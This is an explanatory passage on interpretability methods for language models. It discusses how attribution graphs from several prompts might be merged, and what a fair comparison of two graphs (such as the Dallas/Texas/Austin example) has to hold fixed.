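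Others can now examine these results more easily. Lin and colleagues report that the circuit-tracer library supports the team's transcoders. They also describe a tool by Michael J. Kenney that searches graphs for network motifs, small patterns of connection that biologists study in living systems.

### From execution traces to general algorithms

In the joint review, Lindsey and colleagues describe each attribution graph as an "execution trace" rather than a general algorithm. They point out that discoveries such as the helix for numbers often come from studying many related prompts together. They suggest that future methods could do this automatically by merging graphs, or that researchers could train new replacement models that preserve the relationships between inputs.

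Merging graphs would require a rule for handling their differences. If a program kept only the features that appear in every graph, the merged graph for the twelve "during" prompts would have no feature for saying "during". If it kept everything that appears in any graph, it could create paths that the model never used. For example, if one graph had an edge from A to B and another had an edge from B to C, the merged graph would contain a path from A to C that was in neither original graph.

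Averaging the edges can hide a step that mattered on every prompt. If an edge is +2 on half of the prompts and −2 on the other half, its average is zero. Grouping features by role before merging might help with the "during" prompts, but the result would then depend on how the features were grouped.

A merged graph should also help predict the model's behavior on new prompts. Researchers could merge the graphs for 90 sums, for example, and use the result to predict how interventions would change the model's answers to 10 others. If these predictions were no better than those from the graph of one similar sum, the merged graph would summarize the traces but not yet describe a general algorithm.

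### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Suppose a "Texas" feature appears in a graph for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" but not in a graph for "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The model may have skipped the Texas step on the second prompt, but a researcher would have to rule out several other explanations before concluding that it did.

Both graphs should come from the same model and the same transcoder, since transcoders that differ only in random seed can have few features in common. They should also be traced from the same kind of output. If one graph is traced from "Austin" alone and the other from the ten most likely tokens, pruning may keep different features even if the model did the same thing both times. Using the same pruning threshold helps, but when a feature appears in only one graph, the safest check is to look up its activation in both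 unpruned graphs.

If the feature really is inactive on the second prompt, another Texas feature may have taken its place. The researcher should therefore decide what counts as a Texas feature before looking at the second graph, as Hanna and Ameisen did for planning. The step could also be hidden in an error node, especially if the second graph has a much lower replacement score.

Word order also matters. In the first prompt, "capital" comes before "Dallas", so the model can take it into account when it processes "Dallas". In the second, "capital" comes later, and a language model can't use words it hasn't reached. The computation at "Dallas" may therefore differ for a reason unrelated to whether the model uses a Texas step. Changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" avoids this problem because every other word stays in the same place. The pair of questions about Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin has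 the same advantage.

Researchers can't hold attention patterns or errors fixed across prompts, because the original model produces new ones for each prompt. They can still test whether a step has the same role in both prompts by moving features from one to the other. If California features from the Oakland prompt also changed the answer to "Sacramento" on the reworded Dallas prompt, that would show that the model can use the state as an intermediate step with that wording. To find out whether it did so without intervention, researchers would also have to suppress the Texas features active on the reworded prompt and check whether "Austin" became less likely.
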